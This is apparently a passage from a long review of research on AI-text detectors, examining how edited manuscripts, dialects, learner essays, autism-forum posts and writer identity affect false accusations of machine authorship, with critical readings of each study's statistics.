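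Smirnov's results suggest that a weak correlation with Llama's entropy does not rule out that RobeCzech penalises predictable writing by some measure of its own. The scores of Smirnov's fine-tuned detector followed how typical a text was according to the detector's own internal representation, with a correlation of 0.94 in absolute value. Entropy from GPT-2, a separate model, was no longer a significant predictor once the texts had similar lengths. This objection does not apply to the naive Bayes detector, which only counts words, and nobody outside the company knows what Plagramme measures.

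Plagramme's results on the English essays are the best evidence on whether language or date explains the new findings. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23.1%) and none of the 88 American ones. That rate is much lower than the 2023 average of 61%, so the date probably matters. But progress since 2023 cannot explain why the same program, in the same study, had a gap of 23 points between the English groups and only one point between the main Czech groups.

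Low entropy does not seem to explain the bias either, since entropy was almost uncorrelated with Plagramme's scores on the English essays. Writing in English is not enough to cause the bias, since the ETS detectors that Hao cites showed none on GRE essays. The short length of the TOEFL essays could plausibly explain it, though the study did not test this.

### Tests in other languages

Comparable tests are hard to find. The nearest recent work is *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026), which ran five public detectors, all trained on English, on 1,530 Kazakh passages that predate ChatGPT. One flagged 81.4% of them, and another flagged 79.6% of the student essays and reports. A third flagged nothing, whether written by a human or a machine. After Ozaman reset the thresholds to give 1% false positives on separate Kazakh text, none of the five caught more than 1.3% of the machine passages.

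Ozaman, a native speaker, checked a sample of 52 Kazakh passages and found that only 33 were sound. The rest included broken pages and text that read like machine translation. The worst detector still flagged 28 of the 33 sound passages. A detector that Ozaman built with Kazakh training data flagged 0.9% of human passages and caught 85.2% of the text from generators it had trained on. As with the ETS detectors, most of the improvement came from training on writing by the group being tested. The benchmark does not separate native speakers of Kazakh from learners, although many people in Kazakhstan grow up speaking Russian.

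Ozaman's results also make the suspicion about short texts more plausible. One multilingual detector, trained on Kazakh, flagged 7.6% of the human passages at full length and 24.4% of those cut to their first 50 words. The machine texts in its training data were shorter than the human ones, so it had partly learned to associate short texts with machine writing.

Russian has no published comparison of learners and native speakers either, but *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) shows how easily such a comparison could go wrong. Kirichenko had models write Russian texts on 45 tasks and changed only the wording of the instructions. This shifted the scores from three scoring methods in one direction and those from the fourth, a language model acting as judge, in the other. In another test, a clean-up step left every character of a text in place but changed which lines the software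 counted as headings, and the verdict changed from a confident "machine" to "human".

The non-breaking spaces in the Czech essays were the same kind of accident. Learners' essays and native speakers' essays usually come from separate collections, with different tasks and typists, and any of those differences can affect a detector's results. A sound test would have both groups answer the same question under the same conditions and save their work in the same software.

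## Manuscripts before and after a native speaker edits them

Accidents of this kind are less likely when a test compares each text with a revised version of itself rather than with the work of other writers. Park and colleagues did this with the records of Wordvice, a company that sells English editing. They used 135,389 documents that non-native writers submitted between 2018 and 2025, each paired with the version a native-speaking editor sent back. They call the documents manuscripts, but only 53% came through the academic editing service. Another 38% were for university admission, and most of the rest were business texts, TOEFL writing and translations.

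Comparing each manuscript with its edited version answers the objection that Liang and colleagues' two groups of writers differed in more than first language. Each Wordvice pair has the same author, topic and argument, and the median length changed by only 6.5 words, so any change in score comes from the change in wording. The pairs also improve on the Stanford rewriting experiment, in which ChatGPT changed the words. Wordvice instructs its editors to correct grammar, word choice and clarity while keeping the meaning. Its guidelines forbid AI rewriting and allow AI tools only for catching mechanical errors.

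### The same edits, opposite effects

Park and colleagues ran both versions of each document through 13 publicly available detectors. The 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022 are the most useful, because nearly every flag on them is a false positive. The table gives false positive rates in per cent for ten of the detectors. Park and colleagues report two sets of figures for these years and do not explain why they differ.

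| Detector | Original | Edited | Original, second set | Edited, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Log-likelihood | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 93.9 | 92.7 | 94.4 |
| RADAR | 88.3 | 86.4 | 75.8 | 70.1 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2 | 31.6 | 24.7 | 30.1 |
| LastDE+ | 19.9 | 27.3 | 19.5 | 26.4 |
| MAGE | 16.7 | 7.6 | 21.9 | 8.9 |
| BiScope | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
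| DiVeye | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Binoculars | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The same edits made Fast-DetectGPT, a faster successor to DetectGPT, flag about a quarter more documents, while MAGE, a classifier trained on the output of many language models, flagged fewer than half as many as before. This suggests that detectors do not simply reward writing that sounds native, because a native speaker's corrections should then have pushed all of them towards "human". An author who pays for editing to avoid an accusation would be less likely to be flagged by MAGE but more likely to be flagged by Fast-DetectGPT. Both sets of figures show this contrast, but they differ in the size of the fall for MAGE and in the direction of the change for DiVeye.

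With more than 100,000 pairs, almost any difference is statistically significant, so Park and colleagues also checked which shifts were large enough to matter. Only 7 of the 13 detectors reached the conventional threshold for practical significance. They do not name the seven, but exactly seven detectors had a shift of at least 0.2 standard deviations over all years, the usual minimum for a "small" effect: Entropy, GLTR, Log-rank, BiScope, LastDE+, MAGE and RADAR.

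This count poorly reflects how editing changed the detectors' verdicts. Entropy, GLTR and Log-rank flagged nearly every document before and after editing, and BiScope flagged almost none either time, so their shifts changed almost no verdicts. Fast-DetectGPT, at 0.18, does not meet the cutoff, yet editing added 6.4 points to its false positive rate. Editing materially changed the verdicts of about four detectors: Fast-DetectGPT, LastDE+, MAGE and RADAR.

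### More editing, larger shifts

Park and colleagues measured editing as the number of characters deleted plus the number inserted, divided by the length of the original. If an editor cuts 80 characters from a 1,000-character paragraph and inserts 95, the ratio is 0.175, which is also the median for the whole collection. They then sorted the documents into fifths by this ratio. MAGE's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.032 in the most lightly edited fifth and 0.214 in the most heavily edited. The Entropy detector's score fell by 0.009 in the most lightly edited fifth but rose by 0.032 in the most heavily edited.

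These trends are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are weak. The amount of editing accounts for at most about 4% of the variation in any detector's shifts. For Fast-DetectGPT, the rank correlation is only 0.026.

The amount of editing was not random either, since documents that needed heavy editing presumably began in rougher English. MAGE flagged 25.3% of originals whose ratio was above 0.20, compared with 19% to 22% of all originals, depending on the years counted. After editing, the rates fell to 9.4% and about 9%. So MAGE seems to penalise rough English, and editing removes most of the penalty. In practice, this is a bias against many non-native writers, even if the cause is the wording.

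The later documents fit this interpretation. MAGE flagged 21.9% of the originals from 2018 to 2022 but only 10.1% of those from 2023 to 2025, even though the later set probably contained more machine text because authors had gained access to ChatGPT. Editing also changed MAGE's scores much less in the later period. Many authors may already have been polishing their drafts with a chatbot, which would have left the editors less to correct. A change in the mix of documents could also have contributed.

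The kind of edit also matters. Grammar corrections raised the scores in Smirnov's test. In the Wordvice pairs, they lowered RoBERTa's score by only 0.004, while changes to sentence structure raised it by 0.046. The two results come from different detectors, and RoBERTa's average score on the originals was already 0.92, which left little room for a rise.

### Why some detectors flag everyone

The highest rates depend heavily on how Park and colleagues set the thresholds. Several detectors produce a raw number, such as an average log-likelihood, and not a probability. The researchers converted each of these to a score between 0 and 1 and called everything above 0.5 machine-written. For the Log-likelihood detector, the conversion amounts to this:

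score = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × (5 − entropy)))

The score passes 0.5 whenever the text's entropy is below 5, equivalent to a perplexity below about 148. Ordinary prose rarely has a perplexity higher than that. The essays by American eighth-graders had an average entropy of 2.99 under Llama, and the Wordvice originals' average score of 0.981 corresponds to an entropy of roughly 3.0. A threshold of 5 would therefore flag nearly all native speakers too, so the 99.8% figure reflects the threshold and is not evidence that the detector is biased against non-native academics.

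Hans and colleagues treat a Binoculars ratio below 0.901 as machine text, but Park and colleagues' printed conversion formula gives higher ratios higher "AI" scores and sets the threshold at 1.0. Under that formula, the capybara passage, with a ratio of 0.73, would score 0.21 and count as human.

If the formula is right as printed, the Wordvice originals had an average ratio of about 0.91, close enough to the developers' threshold that the developers' own version might have flagged a large share of the documents. If the formula has a sign reversed, the average was about 1.09 and the near-zero false positive rate stands. In both cases, editing hardly changed the average score (0.384 before, 0.382 after), which agrees with Hans and colleagues' result on grammar-corrected learner essays.

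Park and colleagues say that the changes between original and edited versions do not depend on the threshold. That is true of the scores, but the threshold does affect how many manuscripts change from unflagged to flagged or back. A detector that already flags 99.8% of the originals cannot flag many more after editing, however much the scores change. If the threshold had been set so that it flagged a quarter of the originals, editing might have changed the number flagged by a large amount.

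RoBERTa and RADAR produce probabilities directly, without conversion, so their high false alarm rates are what someone using the default setting would get. Better thresholds would reduce the false alarms but would not make these detectors useful. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* tested four of the 13 (RoBERTa, RADAR, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars) with each threshold set to flag 1% of human abstracts from the journal PNAS. All four missed more than two-thirds of the abstracts rewritten by each AI model.

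### What the pairs leave out

All the Wordvice customers in this collection were non-native writers, and Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison. The pairs show how editing changes a score, but not whether a detector flags non-native academics more often than native ones. Fast-DetectGPT's 25.2% might be just as high for native-speaking academics. The researchers also had no machine-written texts edited by the same people, so they could not check whether editing makes human and machine writing harder to tell apart.

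One of the three researchers, Gahye Jeong, works for Wordvice, which has an interest in evidence that detectors wrongly accuse people who pay for human editing. The mixed results do not look like advertising, though, since several detectors flagged more documents after the company's editors had worked on them. A more practical concern is that the study relies on the company's policy as assurance that editors did not rewrite texts with AI, although this matters little for the documents from before ChatGPT.

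The study didn't test commercial detectors, which are the ones journals and universities usually buy. The evidence suggests that they handle polished academic prose much better. In the study of PNAS abstracts, Pangram labelled one of 5,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 as machine-written. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither study separates native from non-native authors, but if academic polish were enough to trigger these detectors, published abstracts should have triggered them.

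*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* had Gemini 3 Flash edit the older abstracts, and Pangram flagged 64% of the results and GPTZero 38%. The prompt included only the abstract and instructions to improve the wording and make it sound more human. The model did choose many of the words, so these flags are not plain errors. Still, an author who uses a chatbot because they cannot afford a human editor risks being flagged, a risk that Wordvice's customers may avoid. Nobody seems to have tested this by running the Wordvice pairs through a commercial detector.

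### Writing to a strict brief

Kirichenko studied conditions that shape a text before it is written, rather than editing afterward. In the Russian experiment, four language models wrote each text under three sets of instructions: a neutral brief, a strict editorial brief, and a brief to avoid the typical features of machine prose. The comparison between the first two comes closest to testing the effect of a house style or a fixed template.

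Under the strict brief, an index of stylistic features rose by 3.3 points out of 100, and a trained classifier's probability of "machine" rose by 0.05. The other two methods, a perplexity measure and a language model acting as judge, showed no reliable change. Machines wrote all the texts, so the brief alone caused the differences, but they are small. The index rose only because of its formatting features, and fell slightly without them. Kirichenko developed the index and chose its weights before collecting the data.

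The study's human texts are a more direct test of formality. Kirichenko collected 803 of them, all published before 2022, and trained the classifier on 18 splits of the data. The table shows the median false positive rate for each kind of text across the splits that included it.

| Human texts | Number of texts | Median flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific articles | 167 | 6.6% |
| Free-form prose | 180 | 6.4% |
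| Translations | 73 | 3.4% |
| Commercial web copy | 231 | 2.6% |
| News | 152 | 1.3% |

The classifier flagged scientific articles 4.3 percentage points more often than the other human texts in the same tests. Kirichenko calls this an asymmetry by register rather than demographic unfairness, because the affected group is a type of text. Even the link with register is uncertain, since all the formal texts were scientific articles and their subject matter or layout could be responsible. The classifier flagged free-form prose at almost the same rate, though such prose appeared in only two of the 18 divisions. News had the lowest rate although professional editors had worked on it, so polish alone did not make this classifier more likely to flag a text.

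The training data made a far larger difference. Kirichenko always kept the scientific, news and translated texts out of training. One split of the data also left out the commercial web copy, so the only human writing in training was free-form prose by essayists and novelists. The classifier then flagged 52% of the scientific articles as machine-written, but no more than 7% of the news.

### Style and group membership

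Together, the two studies support the view that many errors come from style and that no detector needs to recognise a non-native speaker to make them. Verdicts on the manuscripts of Wordvice's customers changed in both directions after editing, although the writers' first languages stayed the same. The Russian classifier misjudged formal articles without any information about who had written them. Because a native speaker can write rough English and a non-native speaker can learn to write like a journal editor, either can produce the features that a particular detector penalises.

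The errors may still fall unevenly, because people learn styles from schools, employers and journals, which differ between countries. If a detector penalises formal prose, it will flag more people from places where schools teach it, as many in Kenya do, whether or not English is their first language. If it penalises rough English, as MAGE seems to, it will flag more learners of English. A university that found such a gap could not dismiss it as a matter of style, since the students would face the same accusations either way.

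Whether the cause is nativeness or style matters more for the remedy. If nativeness were the problem, a university could set a separate threshold for international students. If the cause is style, a separate threshold would protect fluent international students who do not need it and miss native speakers who write in the penalised style. Adding the missing kind of writing to the training data, as ETS did with learners' essays, addresses the cause more directly. To measure any gap that remains once style is equal, researchers would need manuscripts by native speakers, edited by the same people under the same guidelines. Nobody has yet published such a comparison.

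## Audits of detectors by dialect and social group

To find out which groups detectors wrongly flag most often, researchers need texts labelled by who wrote them. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) describes the broadest collection of this kind. It holds 208,166 pairs, each with a human text and a version of it rewritten by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 3.7. The human texts fall into 41 groups, based on traits including race, gender, age, dialect and political leaning.

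Basu and colleagues, who work for the company behind Grammarly, ran four free detectors at their default thresholds. Desklib, E5 and Radar are trained classifiers. ZipPy measures how well a text compresses alongside a sample of AI writing, as a quick substitute for perplexity.

Three of the groups concern dialect. One is Standard American English. Another is African American English, which many Black Americans speak and which has regular rules of its own. For example, "she be working" describes something she does habitually. The third is Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, known for particles such as "lah". The table gives what Basu and colleagues call recall on the human texts.

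| Detector | African American English | Singlish | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| E5 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| Radar | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| ZipPy | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Every detector has its highest recall on Standard American English, but the gap varies a lot. Recall on African American English is lower by 15 points for Desklib, 26 for E5 and one for ZipPy. Desklib does worst on African American English, while E5 does worst on Singlish.

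### What "recall" means in BAID

Recall is the share of one class of items that a program finds. In AI detection that class is usually machine text, so a recall of 0.20 would mean that the detector missed 80% of it. Basu and colleagues say that they scored only human texts, but they report a precision of 0.38 for Desklib on African American English. Precision is the share of texts given a label that deserve it. If all the texts were human, every text labelled human would be labelled correctly and precision would be 1, so the calculation must have included machine texts somewhere.

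Their appendix lists the share of machine texts that each detector caught, which makes a check possible. Suppose that recall is the share of human texts labelled human. Each human text has one machine counterpart, so:

precision = recall / (recall + share of machine texts missed)

For Desklib on Standard American English, this gives 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.12) = 0.74, which matches the printed value. The formula reproduces the other dialect figures for Desklib, E5 and ZipPy to within about 0.01. The false positive rate is therefore one minus the recall. Radar's figures do not fit, because it would have to miss 121% of the machine tweets in African American English to reach its printed precision. It is safer to leave Radar out.

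| Detector | Dialect | Human texts flagged | Machine texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desklib | African American English | 80% | 66% |
| Desklib | Singlish | 74% | 67% |
| Desklib | Standard American English | 65% | 88% |
| E5 | African American English | 29% | 2% |
| E5 | Singlish | 65% | 9% |
| E5 | Standard American English | 3% | 0% |
| ZipPy | African American English | 2% | 0% |
| ZipPy | Singlish | 2% | 0% |
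| ZipPy | Standard American English | 1% | 0% |

The last column shows that the detectors mostly don't work at all on this material. Desklib flagged people writing African American English more often than it flagged chatbots imitating them, and E5's verdicts on Singlish would have been more accurate if reversed. ZipPy treats the three groups alike only because it labels nearly everything human.

Basu and colleagues conclude that detectors penalise dialect and informal English. The direction of their results supports this, since Desklib and E5 each wrongly flagged both dialects more often than standard English. The size of the gaps is much less certain because of where the texts came from.

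### Short messages from three sources

The tweets in African American English come from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). Most date from 2013, long before chatbots, so a flag on one of them is certainly an error. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) used a random sample of about 110,000 of these tweets, which averaged 41 characters, or roughly eight words. Both the tweets and the Singlish texts, which are phone messages, are far below Turnitin's 300-word minimum.

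Desklib did far better on longer writing in the same benchmark. It wrongly flagged 8% to 20% of blog posts, depending on the blogger's age, and 5% to 11% of political articles. The texts' shortness is probably the main reason it flagged 65% of them even in Standard American English. The rate was 15 percentage points higher for African American English, and dialect may explain some or all of that difference.

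Even that comparison has flaws. Blodgett and colleagues didn't ask the people who wrote the tweets what dialect they spoke. They inferred it with a statistical model, starting from the neighbourhoods where people had posted, and then verified that the language followed known rules of the dialect. The Standard American English texts are translations from African American English. Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020) paid crowd workers to rewrite tweets from the same collection in standard English for *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*. These translations average 22 words, well over twice the length of a typical tweet in the original collection, and the difference in length alone could produce part of the gap.

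Basu and colleagues list 8,070 items from Groenwold and colleagues, who made only 2,019 such pairs. Another source, which pairs sentences in "Gen Z" slang with standard equivalents, has 820 pairs but appears as 3,280 items per group. The benchmark seems to count each text about four times. This matters less than the difference in source, because two thousand different texts would still be enough for a margin of about two points.

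Kirichenko found an extreme case of the source problem in Russian, where a program that knew only each text's source could separate human from machine writing almost perfectly. The crowd workers' pairs could avoid this problem for dialect because each pair gives the same message in both varieties, at 21 and 22 words on average. Running both versions through a detector would isolate the effect of dialect, much as the Wordvice manuscripts isolated the effect of editing. Nobody seems to have published this experiment, though I can't think of an easier one in this area.

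### A contrary result on African American English and Hinglish

Smirnov concludes that detectors are biased against formal prose, not dialect. He tested a fine-tuned classifier on African American English from CORAAL, a collection of transcribed interviews, and on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. With the threshold set to catch 90% of machine text of a familiar kind, the classifier flagged about 0.1% of the texts in each group, compared with 8% of formal essays by native speakers. But at the default threshold, it flagged 46.5% of the Hinglish texts.

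The two thresholds explain much of the disagreement with BAID, where every detector ran at its default. A strict threshold can protect people who write in dialect, but a detector left at its default settings does not. Smirnov's samples are also a favourable case, because transcribed speech is full of false starts and repetitions, which chatbots rarely produce. Basu and colleagues, by contrast, had chatbots imitate each dialect. A threshold that labels all human writing in a dialect as human may also label every machine text in that dialect as human, as happened with ZipPy.

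Neither test used essays of ordinary length by students whose writing contains features of the dialect, which is the case a teacher would want to know about.

### Sixteen detectors on school essays

For *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Kevin Stowe and four colleagues at Pindrop, a company that sells detection products, tested 16 systems on persuasive essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. Some of the systems were variants of the same detector. The essays had labels for race but not for dialect. The researchers combined three public collections and removed duplicates, which left 41,743 essays, including 10,664 by English language learners and 23,555 by pupils from poorer families. They set each system's threshold on a separate sample so that false positives and false negatives were equally common.

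Stowe and colleagues then fitted a regression for each system to predict its errors from the writer's learner status, race, gender and family income, and from the essay's length and perplexity. They counted 12 of the 64 possible effects (16 systems by four attributes) as meaningful because each passed a strict significance test (p < 0.00016) and contributed at least 5% of the regression's predictive power.

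| Attribute | Systems with a meaningful effect | Who was flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Learner status | 4 | Learners, in all four |
| Family income | 5 | Better-off pupils in three, poorer pupils in two |
| Race | 2 | White pupils in one, non-White pupils in the other |
| Gender | 1 | Girls |

Only learner status shifts detectors' results in a consistent direction. *Who Writes What* found a similar pattern in a collection of learner English: the writer's level of English and language environment affected every detector's accuracy, while gender and academic field affected only some detectors.

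The regression adjusts for perplexity, so if learners are flagged because their writing is predictable, it removes part of the harm the audit was meant to find. The unadjusted differences are more relevant to a pupil. Learners' average scores were 0.14 to 0.18 higher than other pupils' in three systems and differed by less than 0.05 in the other 13.

The three systems with large gaps were also poor detectors. Given a random pair of essays, one human and one machine, Ghostbuster scored the machine essay higher 67% of the time, a variant of DeTeCtive 48% and ZipPy 26%, where guessing would give 50%. Desklib scored it higher 99% of the time, with a learner gap of 0.001, and Binoculars 91%, with a gap of 0.010. In *Is AI Text Detection Biased?*, a summary for Pindrop's customers, Stowe (2026) says that better detectors tended to be fairer. Across all 16 systems, the correlation between detection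 performance and gap size is −0.49, just short of the usual standard of significance for so few systems. The comparison of the best and worst systems still makes the claim plausible.

Desklib's results also depend heavily on the threshold. On the BAID essays that come from one of the same three collections, Desklib wrongly flagged 23% of learners' essays and 15% of other pupils' at its default threshold. With a threshold suited to school essays, the gap nearly disappeared. A different version of the detector might have contributed, but a school that adjusted the threshold using its own pupils' past work could presumably get much of the same benefit.

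### Race, and learners who are not White

When Stowe and colleagues divided the pupils into 16 subgroups, seven systems flagged non-White learners significantly more often than everyone else, while only one did so for White learners. They take this as evidence that race matters in combination with learner status. It may, but there were 9,443 non-White learners and only 1,221 White ones. If each set is split evenly into its four subgroups, a gap would have to reach roughly 10 percentage points to be significant for White learners, but only about 4 for non-White learners. Many of the gaps for non-White learners were smaller than 10 points. Comparing the two sets of learners directly would have been a better test than counting significant results.

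The results were less expected when broken down further by race. Of the ten systems for which the team lists a difference, eight gave essays by Black pupils lower machine scores than the rest, and eight gave essays by Asian and Pacific Islander pupils higher ones. Most differences were a few points. In BAID, Desklib also wrongly flagged a slightly smaller share of essays by Black pupils (13%) than by White pupils (14%).

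The detector that flagged 80% of tweets in African American English treated Black pupils' essays much like other pupils' essays. Many Black Americans don't speak the dialect, and those who do may not use it in a school essay. An audit by race therefore can't replace an audit by dialect.

An audit of detectors also can't show who gets accused. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, cite a 2023 survey in which twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino ones reported false accusations of using AI. If the detectors in use resembled those that Stowe and colleagues tested, the software is unlikely to explain that difference, and teachers' own suspicions are a more plausible cause.

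Stowe recommends keeping people involved in important decisions because the human judges in the audit showed no significant bias. The three judges each read 231 to 318 texts, half of them written by Claude, and were right 45% to 53% of the time. With so few texts, a judge could have treated two groups quite differently without the difference reaching significance, and one judge's verdicts did differ by 18 points between richer and poorer pupils. A reviewer who is right about half the time would also be little help to a pupil whom a detector had wrongly flagged.

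### Posts from autism forums

Several autistic students and academics had complained that people and detectors mistake their writing for a machine's. To test this, Chambers and Kelley collected 59,947 Reddit posts, one per user, from 13 forums about autism and 12 general forums with similar personal stories. They ran the posts through OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2, one of the seven detectors in the Stanford test.

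The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. After adjusting for length, perplexity and other features, Chambers and Kelley estimated that the odds of a flag were 25% higher for the autism forums (p = 0.001). Since posts from the autism forums tended to be shorter, they repeated the test on 33,216 posts cut to exactly 300 words. The detector then flagged 1.7% of posts from the autism forums and 1.2% of the others, and the odds of a flag were 50% higher for the autism forums.

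With this many posts, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small in practice, at four extra false flags per thousand posts. If errors are independent, a student who writes 40 essays over a degree would have a 45% chance of at least one false flag at the lower rate and a 54% chance at the higher one, so most of the risk comes from the detector's general error rate.

The cause is also unclear. Perplexity was slightly higher in the posts from the autism forums, so low perplexity, the usual explanation for false positives among learners, does not fit. The subject matter also differed, which may have affected the scores. Chambers and Kelley suspect that the true gap is larger than the measured one, because relatives of autistic people post in the autism forums and some autistic people surely post in the general ones. This mixing would dilute a real difference between the writers,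 but it does not show whether topic produced the measured gap.

The audit used only one detector, an OpenAI model from 2019. It also included a brief test of a second, a free website, which returned the same probabilities to two decimal places. The website was probably running the OpenAI model under another name, which suggests that people may still be using a 2019 detector to judge others' work.

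### Varieties that nobody has tested

There is much less evidence on dialect than on learners. Park and colleagues alone had more than 135,000 documents by non-native writers. The evidence on dialect comes from the short messages in BAID and from Smirnov's two collections, and none of the dialect tests included a commercial detector.

Singlish and Hinglish are the only varieties from outside the United States in these tests, and both samples are informal or mixed with another language. No published test seems to cover Nigerian, Kenyan or Caribbean English, or the English of Indian newspapers and universities, although writers from Kenya and Trinidad have faced public accusations of using AI. Results on Singlish phone messages would be a poor guide to these writers' risk of being falsely flagged. A novelist in Lagos or a columnist in Port of Spain may write in a formal register with few obvious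 marks of dialect, so the false positives that Smirnov found for formal prose could be more relevant to them.

Arabic would suit an audit by dialect, because people usually write news in the standard language and chat in regional dialects. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) tested language models and commercial detectors on 800 Arabic articles and on human articles that other models had lightly polished. It mentions dialects as a difficulty for detection but gives no results by dialect.

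Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) give results by dialect in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, but for only one human judge. This native speaker saw 900 Arabic tweets, one at a time, and judged 50.1% of them correctly.

| Dialect | Human tweets judged human | Machine tweets judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 52% | 44% |
| Moroccan | 54% | 49% |
| Levantine | 69% | 64% |
| Gulf | 81% | 71% |

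The judge could barely tell people from machines in any of the four dialects, but was more likely to answer "human" for Gulf tweets, whether a person or a machine had written them (second column). This tendency may explain why Egyptian writers were much more likely than Gulf writers to be taken for machines (first column).

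## The same press release under different names

Unlike a detector, which processes only the text, a reader usually knows who is supposed to have written it. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) tested whether a writer's apparent identity changes how often people suspect AI. In three online experiments, American adults reviewed profiles of invented freelance marketing writers for a possible job. Each profile had a name, a photo and a sample press release of 300 to 400 words, and only the name and photo indicated the freelancer's group. Brett Larsen and Graham Meyer appeared in all three experiments, first alongside two white women, then two Black men (Andre Booker and Darius Washington), and then two East Asian men (Jun Liu and Fai Zhang).

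The researchers adapted the 16 press releases from real ones written by people. To provoke suspicion, they reworked half of them by hand, making three sentences wordier and swapping common words for rarer ones. An invitation to "meet friendly villagers" in a mobile game became "encounter affable villagers". Each participant read one plain and one wordy release from each of the two groups, in random order, and rated all four on a five-point scale from definitely human to definitely AI. The table combines the "probably" and "definitely" AI ratings. Since AI wrote none of the releases, these are false positive rates.

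| Experiment | Participants | Judged AI-written | Judged AI-written | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 334 | Men 42.2% | Women 35.3% | 0.037 |
| Race | 334 | White 40.2% | Black 37.2% | 0.405 |
| Nationality | 272 | East Asian 42.0% | White American 35.1% | 0.029 |

Kadoma and colleagues had expected readers to suspect men more than women, because of the stereotype that men are keener on technology. They had also expected readers to suspect East Asians more than white Americans, because readers might assume that East Asians needed help with English. They registered both predictions in advance, which makes the two significant results more convincing than p-values this close to 0.05 would otherwise be.

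The gender gap came from the wordy releases. Readers suspected men and women about equally when the text was plain, so an average gap of 7 points implies a gap of around 14 in the wordy half. A stereotype about who uses AI may matter mainly when the text has already made readers suspicious.

However, readers suspected white men 42.2% of the time in the first experiment and 35.1% in the third, even though the two names were the same. That difference is as large as either of the significant gaps. The participants were different people, and chance could explain some of it. Readers may also compare the profiles in front of them, so that Brett Larsen looks like a probable AI user next to Emily Becker and less like one next to Jun Liu. If so, the experiments measure how readers divide their suspicion among candidates, and the gaps might be different for a freelancer whom a client considers alone.

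### Does writing style explain the nationality gap?

The nationality gap was significant when nationality was the only predictor in the model (p = 0.029). Kadoma and colleagues then fitted a model with nationality, writing style and the interaction between the two, which measures whether the nationality gap differs between plain and wordy texts. Writing style was significant in this model, but nationality (p = 0.261) and the interaction (p = 0.807) were not, so they conclude that the nationality gap is no longer significant once style is taken into account.

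Style cannot explain the gap, because every participant read one plain and one wordy release from each group, so the East Asian profiles did not have wordier texts. The two p-values probably differ because they come from tests of different quantities. In a model with an interaction, the usual default in statistical software makes the nationality term measure the gap in only one of the two styles, using half the ratings. If the gap were identical in both styles, halving the data would by itself raise a p-value of 0.029 to about 0.12. Similarly, in the gender experiment, wordy style clearly raised suspicion when it was the only predictor (p < 0.001), but its p-value was 0.058 in the model with an interaction.

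The researchers also repeated the analysis without participants aged 55 to 64, who made up about a quarter of the sample. The nationality gap was then significant both without style in the model (p = 0.017) and with it (p = 0.011). Dropping people normally makes a result less significant, so either the model with style left out the interaction or the result depends a good deal on who took part. The gender gap, by contrast, lost its significance in the simple comparison (p = 0.116).

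American readers probably suspected the East Asian profiles more often. Treating the ratings as independent gives the 6.9-point gap a margin of error of about six points either way, so the gap could be anything from trivial to large. A p-value of 0.261 does not show that the gap is zero. The experiment also gives no good evidence that wordiness makes the gap larger or smaller.

Whatever its size, the gap comes from readers' beliefs about writers, because the press release was in the same polished corporate English whether it carried the name Jun Liu or Brett Larsen. The experiments therefore cannot show how readers would treat a press release with features of Singlish or African American English. Each group was also represented by only two names and eight photos. An AI image generator made the photos, and if one group's faces looked less natural, the picture may have led readers to suspect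 that a machine wrote the text.

### From suspicion to hiring

Participants also rated how likely they were to hire each freelancer, from 0 to 100. In the nationality experiment, the average rating fell from about 75 at the lowest level of suspicion to about 40 at the highest, for both East Asian and white profiles. It roughly halved for both men and women in the gender experiment, and it also fell for both Black and white freelancers.

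Kadoma and colleagues found no significant difference in hiring between groups in any of the experiments (p = 0.411 for gender, 0.330 for race and 0.982 for nationality). But their models hold suspicion constant. Readers were equally willing to hire an East Asian and a white freelancer whom they suspected to the same degree. That means suspicion reduces each group's chances by about the same amount, but one group could still be hired less often if its members are suspected more often.

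A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose readers give every suspected freelancer 40 and everyone else 75. East Asian freelancers, with 42.0% suspected, would average 60.3, and white Americans, with 35.1% suspected, would average 62.7. The models would still show no nationality effect, because suspicion accounts for the whole 2.4-point difference. The real difference is probably smaller, since 40 and 75 correspond to the two ends of the scale and many readers were less sure. A direct comparison might also have missed a difference of this size. If hiring scores had a standard deviation of 25, the margin of error would be about three points. The averages also don't show that the loss falls entirely on the suspected freelancers, who lose 35 points each in this example.

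The calculation assumes that suspicion causes the fall in ratings. The experiments can't establish this, because readers formed their own suspicions, and some may have blamed AI only after deciding that a release was bad. Other research suggests that at least part of the effect is causal. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a psychology study in which people judged creative writing more harshly if they believed that AI had produced it. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) also found what they call an "AI penalty" for messages that AI had written or helped to write. Neither study used press releases, so the size of the penalty for freelancers is uncertain.

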